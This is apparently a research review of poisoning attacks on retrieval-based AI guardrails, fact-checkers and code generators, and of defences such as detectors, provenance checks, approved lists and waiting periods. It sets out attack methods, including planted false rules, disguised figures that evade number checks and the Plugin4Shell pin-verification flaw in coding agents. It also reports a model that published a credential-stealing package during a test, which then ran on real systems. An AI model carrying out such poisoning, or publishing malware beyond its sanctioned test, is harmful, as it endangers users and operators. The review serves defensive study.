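Solanki and colleagues describe the attack as corrupting the system's decisions, but they counted a mission as a failure whenever a false rule was in the prompt, regardless of what the vehicles did next. They measured only one factor in the two-factor formula from the question-answering research, the chance of retrieval, which was 0.85 with one false rule. The attack would change about 42% of decisions if the model followed that rule half the time it received it, but 8.5% if the model followed it one time in ten.

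One of their examples shows why the second factor matters. When the operator ordered the system to secure all the gates, the false rule ranked first and the genuine rule about keeping a vehicle at each gate ranked second. The model received both rules, and the researchers don't report which one it followed.

With five false rules, the model would seldom have had such a choice. The prompts for the 20 commands contained an average of 2.65 false rules each, so genuine rules filled only 7 of the 60 slots, and at least 13 prompts contained no genuine rule. With those prompts, a model might still refuse a dangerous order because of its training, but it would have retrieved nothing showing that the operator's real policy was different.

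### A detector with a perfect score

Solanki and colleagues also built a defence, CLD-KB, which checks each retrieved rule before the model receives it. Its two parts both work on the rules' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

The first part is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that learns only from genuine examples. It draws a boundary around the genuine rules and flags anything outside it.

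The second part uses the three categories. A genuine rule about capabilities should be close to other capability rules and further from the rest, while the false rules were about equally far from all three categories. For each rule r, the detector finds the distance d to the nearest rule in each category and calculates

spread(r) = largest d − smallest d.

The detector flags a rule when the spread of its distances is below the threshold of 0.17. A rule with distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35 has a spread of 0.30 and passes, while one with distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 has a spread of 0.10 and is flagged.

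If either part flags a rule, the system permanently deletes it and moves on to the next-best match, until it has three rules that pass. In the test, CLD-KB flagged all 24 false rules and none of the 60 genuine ones. No false rule reached the prompt at any level of poisoning. The check added about 7 milliseconds per mission.

An ordinary one-class SVM did almost as well as CLD-KB, catching all 24 false rules with one false alarm. The new category test therefore improved the result by at most one rule, and probably didn't improve it at all. CLD-KB flags a rule if either of its two parts flags it, so adding the category test can't remove a false alarm raised by the other part. The one-rule difference must come from how the researchers set the SVM's boundary.

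### How much does the perfect score prove?

The researchers chose the threshold for the category test after measuring both groups. Every genuine rule had a spread above 0.20 and every false rule had one below 0.15, so they put the threshold in the gap. Any threshold in that gap would separate these two groups perfectly. To test the threshold properly, they would have to apply it to rules they hadn't used to choose it.

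The genuine rules had another advantage, because they were the same 60 rules that the detector used for comparison. Under the formula as written, each genuine rule's closest match in its own category is itself, at a distance of zero. Suppose an operator writes a new capability rule with distances of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30. Its spread is 0.15, so the detector flags it. If the same rule had been in the original set, its smallest distance would be zero and its spread would be 0.30, so it would pass. The researchers may have excluded each rule from its own comparison, but they don't mention doing so.

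The SVM's published settings raise a similar doubt. The SVM rates the similarity of two rules as exp(−0.1 × d²), where d is now the distance between their rescaled embeddings. Each embedding has 768 numbers, and the researchers rescaled each number to have a variance of 1 across the 60 rules. The average d² between two rules is then about 1,500, which makes their similarity about e⁻¹⁵⁰, or practically zero. With these settings, each rule is similar only to itself, and the SVM would flag almost any text that isn't one of the original 60 rules, whether good or bad. That would explain why it caught every false rule, but it would also make the SVM little more than a list of approved rules.

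False alarms would be harmful, because CLD-KB deletes whatever it flags without human review. An operator might add an urgent safety rule and lose it the first time the retriever selected it. The study includes no genuine rules that were new to the detector, so it can't show how often this would happen.

The researchers also tested only their own attack. They argue that the SVM would catch false rules that got past the category test, but they leave attacks designed to avoid the detector to future work. Other detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026), a detector with a reported detection rate of 94% caught only 27% to 38% of fluently written false evidence.

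### Why not use the clean copy?

In the attack study, the judge compares each rule in the prompt with a verified copy of the 60 rules and flags any rule that isn't there. This check is very reliable, but it makes the detector look unnecessary. If the operator has a trusted copy, the system could retrieve its rules from that copy, and the false ones would never reach the model. The detector also depends on trusted rules, because it has to learn from them when the system starts.

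The comparison may have been mainly a way to score the experiment. If so, a judge in a real deployment might have no clean copy and would have to detect a wrong rule from its content. The paper also describes the judge as identifying contradictions between a retrieved rule and the verified ones, which is harder than looking for a missing entry.

A better reason to have a detector is that rules change. A copy that someone verified last month doesn't contain a rule that a commander approved this morning, so an exact comparison would reject the new rule. A detector could help decide which new rules deserve a closer look. But CLD-KB's false alarm rate on new rules is unknown, and analyzing a rule's wording can't establish whether the commander approved it.

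For a rulebook of 60 entries that rarely changes, the simplest protection is probably to store the approved copy where the attacker can't write to it and have a person approve each change. This would be much harder for a corpus with thousands of entries from many contributors.

### Poisoned reference files in a network defence system

Poisoned reference files may do less damage if a system doesn't use them to reach its verdict. In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025), Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta attacked a system that protects networks of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and industrial sensors. A conventional classifier first identifies the type of attack from the network traffic. The system then looks up a description of that attack and the device's specifications, which ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses to explain the traffic and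 recommend countermeasures. The descriptions come from research papers and official sources such as NIST, according to *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (2025).

Ikbarieh and colleagues replaced the descriptions with slightly reworded versions. They compared the model's answers before and after the change for 28 attack classes from two collections of network traffic. Eight other language models and the researchers scored the answers out of 10.

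| Traffic collection | Scored by | Original descriptions | Altered descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 |

The answers became somewhat worse but remained useful. In one case, the attack was a port scan, in which an intruder probes a device to find out which services it offers. With the altered description, the model still recommended sensible firewall rules, but it left out a tool made specifically to detect port scans and connected the traffic less clearly to the attack. The researchers scored this answer 8 and the original 10.

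Even these modest drops may be overestimates. The human scorers had designed the attack. The published template for the language-model scorers always puts the answer based on the original description first, and order can affect such scores. The researchers also don't compare two answers based on the same original description, which would show how much the scores vary by chance. Still, both kinds of scorer found a decline in both collections, so the effect is probably real.

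The model's prompt still contained the right name for the attack and the real traffic data, and a strong model can explain what a port scan is without looking it up. A poisoned description of a new or obscure attack might do more harm.

The classifier that detects attacks doesn't use the descriptions, and the researchers didn't attack it. The poisoning therefore made the advice worse but didn't cause the system to miss any attacks. The designers had kept language models out of detection because the models need too much computing power for small devices. That choice also limited the harm a poisoned reference file could do.

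### False evidence for automated fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker looks up evidence about a claim and returns a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Fact-checkers aren't AI guardrails, so studies of them are indirect evidence. But their task is closer to a guardrail's than ordinary question answering is, and the studies measure whether the verdict changed, which Solanki and colleagues did not measure.

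In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. They used only claims that the systems had judged correctly before the attack. The claims had an average of 823 pieces of genuine evidence each. Adding false evidence equal to 1% of that number (about eight items per claim) reversed the verdict for 42.4% of claims with DEFAME and 46.0% with InFact. If verdicts such as "not enough evidence" also count as errors, the attack made DEFAME wrong on 55.8% of the claims and InFact wrong on 65.3%.

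False evidence changed verdicts in the InFact test even though it made up only about a quarter of the evidence the system retrieved. Breaking up the claims gave some protection against the older PoisonedRAG attack. With eight times as much false evidence, that attack reversed 57.4% of a simple fact-checker's verdicts, compared with 42.4% and 45.3% for the two more elaborate systems. Breaking up the claims gave little or no protection against the new attack at the 1% level, which reversed 43.4% of the simple system's verdicts.

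Both fact-checkers explain their verdicts, and the researchers used these explanations to decide where false evidence would have the most effect. Without this step, the attack's success rate against InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Guardrails that explain their decisions could have the same weakness. An operator could reduce it by giving users only a short reason and recording the details, including which entries the guardrail consulted, in an internal log.

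He and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. A filter that looks for suspicious clusters of documents cut the share of verdicts reversed to about 26% for both systems, which is still high for tools meant to catch falsehoods.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether false passages could cause a wrong verdict when genuine evidence was in the same prompt. They took 100 claims from each of four collections, covering general knowledge, science, climate change and health, and planted up to five false passages per claim. When the system retrieved ten passages, at least half were genuine, yet the attack produced the wrong verdict 75% of the time on average across 11 models. When the system retrieved only five, the rate was 86%. With Llama 3.3 70B, a single false passage per claim in a corpus of 5.4 million passages caused the wrong verdict for 58% of the general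 knowledge claims.

The attack succeeded much more often when the model knew less beforehand. Wu and colleagues sorted another set of general knowledge claims by how GPT-4o judged them before the attack. The attack succeeded on 52% of the claims that the model had judged correctly both with and without evidence, and on 98% of those for which it had answered "not enough information" both times. This supports the suspicion, raised by the SOSecure examples, that false advice is more dangerous on obscure subjects than on famous ones, though familiar subjects were not safe either.

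One attempted defense, having the fact-checker judge each passage separately and take a majority vote, raised the attack's success rate by an average of 21.3 percentage points. A genuine passage often proves little by itself, so it gets a vote of "not enough information", while the false passages were written to settle the question. A guardrail could have the same problem if it judged a request against each retrieved rule separately, because some policies only make sense when several rules are read together.

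The false passages were also hard to recognise from their wording. A fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests left out who published each passage and when, which real fact-checkers can also consider.

Qazi and colleagues studied poisoning at an earlier stage, when false evidence gets into the material used to train a fact-checker, but the evidence it looks up afterwards is clean. The poisoning roughly halved the fact-checker's score on a standard measure of accuracy when there were six possible verdicts, ranging from true to an outright lie, but lowered it by only about 7% when there were three. They suggest that a finer scale is easier to attack because a small change is enough to move a claim to the next verdict. If the same is true of poisoned lookups, a guardrail with many risk levels may be easier to shift by one level than one that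 can only allow or block. That shift may also matter less, unless it changes whether the guardrail blocks a request.

### Clean guidance against a poisoned library

Trustworthy guidance can also counteract poison from another source. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, built CodeGuarder, an addition to code generators that look up examples before writing code. It keeps security guidance, derived from known vulnerabilities and their fixes, in a separate library. For each programming request, CodeGuarder identifies the riskiest parts of the task, looks up guidance on what has gone wrong in similar code and adds it to the prompt.

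In the researchers' own tests, CodeGuarder raised the share of secure code by an average of 31.53% when an attacker had poisoned the example library and knew what users would ask for. The increase was 21.91% when the attacker didn't know what they would ask for. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%.

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) then tested CodeGuarder against a stronger attack. The attack again targeted code generators, not guardrails. The researchers added one poisoned example for each of 85 programming tasks to a library of 12,053 clean examples. An attack succeeded if the retriever picked the poisoned example and the model's code contained the security flaw the attacker had chosen.

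| Model | Successful attacks (of 85) | Successful attacks with CodeGuarder | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 | 25% |

CodeGuarder lowered the attack's success rate from between 0.80 and 0.93 to between 0.40 and 0.71, but it didn't keep the poison out. In the Code Llama test, 84 of the 85 poisoned examples still reached the prompt, so the model saw both the good advice and the bad example, and it often followed the example.

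Some of the flaws would have occurred without the poison. With only clean examples in the library, Code Llama still wrote the flaw in question for 25 of the 85 tasks, so the poison accounts for about 54 of its 79 failures. Some of the 60 failures that remained with CodeGuarder were probably ordinary mistakes too. The counts also depend on which language model judged whether the code was flawed. For Qwen's code, a second judge model counted 85 successful attacks without CodeGuarder and 52 with it, compared with 68 and 34 in the table. Both sets of counts show a large improvement, but they differ on how many attacks still succeeded.

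CodeGuarder helped Qwen, the general-purpose model, about twice as much as the two models specialised in code. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern without poisoning. Secure code increased by 20% for GPT-4o and 31% for DeepSeek-V3, both general-purpose models, but by only 16% and 14% for two specialised ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at following instructions, but Qwen was the smallest of the three models Gadey and colleagues tested, so size can't be the whole explanation.

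In both studies, the attacker poisoned only the code examples, not the security guidance. If an attacker corrupted the guidance, the models that benefit most from good guidance might also be the most easily misled.

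## Does knowing where guidance came from make it safe to use?

A guardrail needs provenance to check whether a commander approved a rule. Provenance is verifiable information about who published an entry, what it was made from, and whether it has changed since. Package registries have the most developed systems for recording provenance, and the same methods could protect rulebooks, manuals and other collections of guidance.

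### How a provenance check works

1. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint derived from its contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. With a well-designed hash function, nobody has enough computing power to make a second file with the same hash.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.
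3. The publisher, or the service that builds the software, issues an attestation, a signed statement of where the file came from. On PyPI, an attestation links a file to the source repository, the automated workflow that built and uploaded it, and the exact version of the source code, as PyPI (2024) explains.
4. Before using the file, a program computes the hash of what it actually received, verifies the signature and compares the publisher in the attestation with the one it expected.

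Let f be the file the program received, H the hash function, h the hash in the attestation, p the publisher it names and p* the publisher the program expected. The program should accept the file only if

H(f) = h, the signature is valid, and p = p*.

This protects people only if a program carries out the last step and gets p* from somewhere other than the file it is checking. The formula also doesn't cover whether the contents are safe or true.

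### What package registries offer

On PyPI, attestations usually come with trusted publishing. A project registers the repository and workflow it publishes from, and PyPI accepts releases from that workflow, so the project no longer needs a long-lived access token that a thief could steal. The signatures on the attestations come from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub publishing tool produce attestations by default.

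PyPI's older signature system, PGP, required maintainers to manage their own keys. When PyPI reviewed its stored PGP signatures, it found many that neither PyPI nor its users could verify. It now checks every attestation at upload and rejects any that fail. Trail of Bits, which helped build the new system, reports in *Attestations* (2024) that the system also has stronger cryptography.

npm has its own versions of trusted publishing and attestations. A separate framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process protects its records. At build level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the project's own build steps. The levels grade the build process, so malicious source code can go through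 a level 3 build and come out with a perfectly good record.

Most files uploaded to PyPI still have no attestation. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing and that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. Adoption has grown since the launch in November 2024, when *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported that 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them. But a guardrail that blocked every file without an attestation would have rejected 83% of the files uploaded in 2025, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The 17% is a share of uploads, so it doesn't show how many of the packages that people and agents install have attestations.

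A missing attestation may be more informative when earlier versions of the package had one. If a package has had attestations for two years and its newest version has none, that is a good reason for a guardrail to hold the new version back.

### Malware with valid provenance

Attackers who take over the process that issues attestations don't need to forge them. On 1 June 2026, attackers compromised 32 npm packages from the software company Red Hat. They hijacked the automated build process, which then produced valid SLSA attestations for the malicious versions, according to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026). Two days later, the same campaign hit 57 more packages. Red Hat said none of its official products were affected.

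In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a programming tool, on npm, all with valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The malware stole cloud passwords and keys, then republished itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry (Endor Labs, *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*). In September, the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package that also had valid provenance (Mascellino, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, 2026).

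These attacks hit ordinary software users and developers, and none is known to have involved a guardrail. But a guardrail that applied the formula above would have accepted all the attested packages, because the hashes matched, the signatures were valid, and the publisher was the expected one. In the Red Hat case, the attestations were also accurate, since the packages did come from Red Hat's build process.

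A flaw in npm's trusted publishing weakened the check on the publisher's identity. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, which someone else could take after the project renamed the repository. The security company Bloom Security, which called the flaw SlugFest, found more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over without stealing a password, according to Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026). GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the flaw in early October 2026. The exposed packages had about 10 million downloads altogether, according to both Spcnet.it and Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026), though these were not downloads of malware.

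Provenance has a better record as a tool for investigators. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes how responders could audit malicious activity during and after the compromise of Ultralytics, a Python project that used trusted publishing and attestations. Similarly, if a guardrail's log records the publisher and version of each retrieved entry, its operator could find every decision that relied on a bad entry.

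### Do forum posts and documentation have anything similar?

Nothing comparable is in wide use for forum posts or documentation. Stack Overflow shows each post's author, date and past edits, but the author is usually just an account name, and the posts carry no signatures. Someone who receives a copy of an answer has to go back to the site to check whether it is complete and unaltered.

Documentation has slightly more protection because it normally comes from the publisher's own website. An encrypted connection confirms that a page came from a particular domain and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't reveal whether an intruder edited the page on the server. If the domain expires, whoever registers it next can also get a valid certificate, so the connection would look just as secure. C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed editing history to media files, but publishers use it mainly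 for images and video.

An operator can record some provenance without the publisher's help. Whenever staff copy a page into the corpus, they can save its address, the date, its hash and the name of the person who approved it. A later change to the stored copy would then be easy to detect. This would work well for SOSecure's dated copy of Stack Overflow, because it doesn't change between updates. But the hash can't reveal anything false that was already on the page when staff copied it.

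### RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies provenance to collections of government documents. It protects AI models that answer citizens' questions about taxes and benefits, where one wrong figure can cost someone money. RAGShield is itself a guardrail because it can block a retrieved passage before it reaches the model, but the model it protects is an ordinary question-answering system.

It has three main layers:

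- **Provenance.** A document needs a valid signature to enter the collection, so an outsider can't simply add one.
- **Number checks.** Software extracts the dollar amounts and percentages from each document, works out what each one refers to, and compares it with the figures that other documents give for the same thing.
- **A calendar.** US agencies change most of these figures at known times of year, so the system flags a change at any other time.

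The number checks and the calendar exist because provenance checks don't stop insiders. Suppose an employee who has a valid signing key changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 and signs the new version. The signature is genuine, so a system that checks only provenance accepts the document. Patil states as a formal result that, against such an insider, the attack success rate with provenance alone equals the rate with no defence.

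Detectors that compare embeddings don't help much either. In one of Patil's examples, raising a deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the passage's embedding almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1. The explanation starts from the fact that many models make a passage's embedding by averaging over its tokens, the words and word fragments that it consists of. If a passage d has n tokens and an edited version d′ differs in t of them, then

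distance between the embeddings of d and d′ ≤ (t / n) × B,

where B is the largest change in any one token's contribution. A figure that takes up 2 of 200 tokens can move the embedding by at most 1% of B, whether the change is $1 or $50,000. The proof assumes that the other tokens' contributions stay the same, which isn't true of most modern models, because they interpret each token in the light of its neighbours. Patil's measurements support the conclusion anyway. Across 174 altered passages and two embedding models, no edit moved the embedding by as much as 0.03.

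Many safety rules contain numbers, such as the largest payment an agent may make without approval. CLD-KB relies entirely on embeddings, so it would probably miss a fake rule that matched a genuine one except for the number.

### How strong are the results?

Patil's main test used 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, the IRS. Patil changed each of 86 figures that appeared in at least two passages in five ways, which made 430 attacks. Most changes raised the figure by $1 to $1,000, and the rest lowered it by about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. RAGShield detected all 430 attacks, while a detector based on embeddings missed 351 (82%).

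The test provides little evidence about provenance, because every attack assumed an insider with a valid signature. In a smaller test, the number checks alone stopped all 100 attacks. The claim that the provenance layer keeps outsiders out is based on the design, not on a measured result, but it is reasonable as long as outsiders cannot obtain a key.

The perfect detection rate also came from a favorable test setup. The collection contained 199 distinct kinds of figure, and Patil attacked only the 86 that a second passage could confirm. For the other 113, RAGShield may have nothing to compare an altered figure with. In a side test with three simulated sources, RAGShield detected only 83% of the changes, even though nobody had tampered with the reference figures.

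The false alarm rate is even less certain. Patil reports no false alarms on 100 harmless passages, but those came from Wikipedia and contained no government figures, so the number checks had nothing to examine. A crude filter that flagged every tax figure would have earned the same perfect scores on both tests. Real government documents often give several correct figures for similar things, such as different deductions for single and married people, and these are the most likely to cause false alarms. If Congress changed a deduction mid-year, RAGShield would flag the correct new figure.

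Patil also tested seven ways an attacker might disguise a number. Three always worked, and in all 43 of the 139 attempts got past the system. Patil argues that a disguised number is also harder for the answering model to use, which would make these attacks less effective. That may be true of TinyLlama, the very small model in the study's end-to-end test, but a current model would probably interpret most disguised numbers correctly.

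### Plugin4Shell: the check that four coding agents left out

The four-step check can also fail because nobody performs the last step. Coding agents install plugins, which add instructions and tools, from online catalogues called marketplaces. A plugin's owner can change its code at any time, so a marketplace can "pin" the plugin to a reviewed version, using a hash that identifies that version. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that a plugin can reach users without a pin, in which case users receive whatever its repository contains at that moment.

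Pinning turned out to be unreliable too. In May 2026, researchers at the security company AIR found that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) asked for the pinned version of a plugin but never confirmed that they had received it (*Plugin4Shell*). An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent load different code while the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version. In the notation above, the agents had h but never checked that H(f) = h.

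The attacker could then run code on the user's computer with all the agent's permissions. The user didn't have to click anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). Users who had chosen a reviewed, pinned plugin from a marketplace they trusted were also exposed.

An attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, which limits the danger. But owners can turn malicious, lose their passwords or hand a project to someone else. AIR had earlier reported hijacks of 925 skills through repository takeovers, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR, which sells protection for agent add-ons, also says Plugin4Shell left millions of agents vulnerable. That figure is an estimate of how many agents were exposed, not how many were compromised.

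Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that compares what the agent has loaded with the pin and stops if they differ. The fix has to be in the agent because a marketplace can't detect what an agent ends up loading. AIR notified all four companies in June. The table shows each product's status as of late September, based on Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages.

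| Agent | First fixed version | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No public sign of a fix on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters found that Anthropic's release notes for the fixed version didn't mention the flaw. It also found that as of 18 September, three months after AIR had told the four companies, the flaw had no CVE number and none of them had published an advisory. A guardrail that checked for known vulnerabilities before letting an agent install a plugin would have found nothing about this one on that date.

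The victims in this case would have been coding agents and their users. A guardrail that downloads a pinned version of its rules from a repository would have the same weakness if it didn't check that the rules it loaded match the pin. For a text file, that check takes a fraction of a second.

### Genuine but wrong

Even a complete and correct provenance check shows only that a text is authentic. The simplest example is slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package name that an AI model invented. The attacker can create a repository, set up trusted publishing and obtain a valid attestation that correctly identifies the repository as the source. A guardrail could detect a wrong publisher by comparing it with the right one, but an invented package has no right publisher.

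Attestations might still improve a classifier such as Raj and Sahu's, which relied heavily on whether a package linked to GitHub. Anyone can link to somebody else's repository, but an attestation proves that the package came from the repository it names. However, a careful squatter would have both a link and an attestation, and many legitimate packages have no attestation.

A verified publisher may also not be a person. Trent recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 opened a PyPI account and published a package that stole passwords and keys. PyPI could link the package to the account, but no person had opened that account. The model acted on the assumption that it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Because it checked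 software, the scanner was the closest to a guardrail of the known victims.

Authentic documentation can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. The companies whose llms.txt files pointed to unregistered packages had published those files themselves, so signatures on the files would have been valid. The criminals behind the fake Solana interface also wrote its documentation themselves. A signature would have proved that the text came from them, which would have helped a guardrail only if it already had them on record as criminals.

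GitHub stated in its reference page for Copilot's command-line tool that later changes to a plugin's repository could not affect a pinned plugin, according to Digital Matters. The page was genuine, and GitHub was best placed to know how its product behaved, but Plugin4Shell still worked on Copilot. A guardrail that consulted the page to decide whether pinned plugins were safe would have wrongly approved them.

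## How well do filters, approved lists and waiting periods keep bad entries out?

Provenance identifies who published an entry, not whether it is harmful, so operators have to check for harm in other ways. They can do this at several points, from before an entry goes public until after it has done damage. Most of the evidence is only indirectly about guardrails, because it comes from question-answering systems and from package registries, where the victims are developers and coding agents.

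### Review before entry

The earliest check happens before anyone can download an entry. npm, which hosts more than 3.57 million packages, lets people publish openly with very little gatekeeping, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). Systems that distribute software for a whole computer are stricter. Nesbitt explains in *package managers need to cool down* (2026) that a maintainer must accept a new version of a program before it reaches users of Fedora, a version of Linux, or Homebrew, a Mac installer. On Debian, another version of Linux, an upload first goes into an "unstable" edition and moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days.

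PyPI receives too many uploads for people to read them all, but software can do most of the sorting. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) covers 91,949 packages collected in 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. Its detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a similar test in which a detector flagged 144 of 64,348 uploads. Reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, and the other 31 were harmless demos and pranks. PyPI's staff could check this many flagged packages by hand. Neither test shows how many malicious packages the detector missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

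SOSecure's rule that a forum thread needs one upvote is a much lighter form of review.

Review can't catch an entry that becomes harmful later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep researchers in which a harmless script relied on another package without fixing its version. The script's own files never changed, but its behaviour could change whenever the other package did. No reviewer could have found malicious code, because none existed yet. Requiring fixed versions would close this gap with very little effort.

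A patient attacker can also win reviewers' trust. This happened before the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

### Approved lists

With an approved list, a guardrail accepts only the packages, websites or documents that the operator has named, and blocks or flags everything else. This protects against slopsquatting much better than an existence check does, because registering an invented name doesn't add it to the list.

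Approved lists also leave out many legitimate entries. PyPI hosts nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE* (2026). A list of the 20,000 most popular, like the one Spracklen and colleagues used, would cover about 3% of them. Those 20,000 probably account for most installations, but a guardrail that relied on the list would reject almost every new or specialised library. Users who often meet wrong refusals may also start overriding them by habit. Direct measurements of approved lists in AI systems are hard to find, so it isn't clear how serious these problems are in practice.

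An approved list also fails when an approved entry is later compromised. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up login details, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says these packages had more than 2 billion combined downloads a week, so they would be on almost any approved list. A verified publisher isn't a guarantee either. *Dependency cooldowns* mentions a verified publisher's extension for the code editor VS Code that contained a backdoor for 18 minutes.

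An operator could pin each approved package to an exact version. That would have kept out the malicious versions of chalk and debug, but somebody would then have to approve every update.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a program refuse any package version that has been public for less than a set time. If a malicious version stays available for a time L before the registry removes it, a waiting period w keeps it out whenever L is shorter than w. The share of attacks blocked is therefore

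P(L < w).

For well-known attacks, L is usually short. The malicious versions of chalk and debug were available for about two hours. According to Datadog Security Labs, a one-day wait would have stopped the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, from spreading in 2026. William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so P(L < 7 days) is 80% for that small sample. GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, most of which a waiting period could have filtered out.

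These figures probably overstate the protection a guardrail would get, because they come from famous attacks on popular packages, which people notice quickly. A package registered under an invented name may have very few users to notice a problem. *CHASE* cites a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. No practical waiting period would have stopped it. GitHub concedes that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

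Even a one-day waiting period would have blocked the first installations in Hertz's experiment with unregistered names in company documentation. But it would have allowed the same packages once they were a day old, unless someone had reported them by then.

Support for waiting periods has spread quickly since September 2025. The table is based on Nesbitt's survey, which Nesbitt has kept updating.

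| Language | Support for a minimum age |
| --- | --- |
| JavaScript | pnpm and Yarn (September 2025), Bun (October 2025), npm (February 2026) |
| Python | uv (December 2025), pip 26.1, Poetry 2.4 |
| Ruby | Bundler (June 2026) |
| Elixir | Hex 2.5 |
| Rust | Cargo, experimental only (August 2026) |
| Go, PHP, Dart | Proposals under discussion |
| Java, Swift | Nesbitt found no proposal |

An optional waiting period protects only the projects that turn it on. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, and found that only 135 (9%) had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option. Among configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. On 14 July, GitHub made three days the default for everyone (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package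 cooldown*, 2026).

That default covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A coding agent that runs an install command itself bypasses Dependabot, so the package manager or a guardrail that looks up the publication date has to enforce the waiting period.

### Do waiting periods delay security fixes?

A waiting period also delays good releases. If a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, a three-day wait leaves users exposed for three more days. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately and delays only routine ones. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait when a warning has been published about the installed version, and Bundler lets users turn the wait off for a single command.

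Automatic exemptions from the waiting period work only after someone has published an advisory, so a fix released quietly before then has to wait like any other update. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of the first vulnerable version of an npm package and a public advisory. Waiting a week for a new release will therefore almost never reveal its ordinary flaws.

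An extra week adds only about 0.3% to the total exposure time of a flaw that has gone unnoticed for 71 months. The days after an advisory are much more dangerous because attackers know where to look, so an exemption matters most then. But a guardrail that grants exemptions has to consult vulnerability records, another outside source that can be late or wrong.

### If everybody waits, who finds the malware?

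*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait to install a new version depend on others to install it first and get hacked, and that the system would stop working if everyone waited.

That is only partly true, because scanners and researchers can examine a package without becoming victims, as Sonatype's scanner did with pytoileur. Still, some attacks are discovered only when somebody runs the code, and those would be found later if everyone waited.

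The essay proposes that registries hold every upload in a queue before releasing it, as Debian does. A queue would protect people who never change a setting and give maintainers time to notice a release they hadn't authorised. But it would delay urgent fixes for everyone unless the registry had staff to speed them up.

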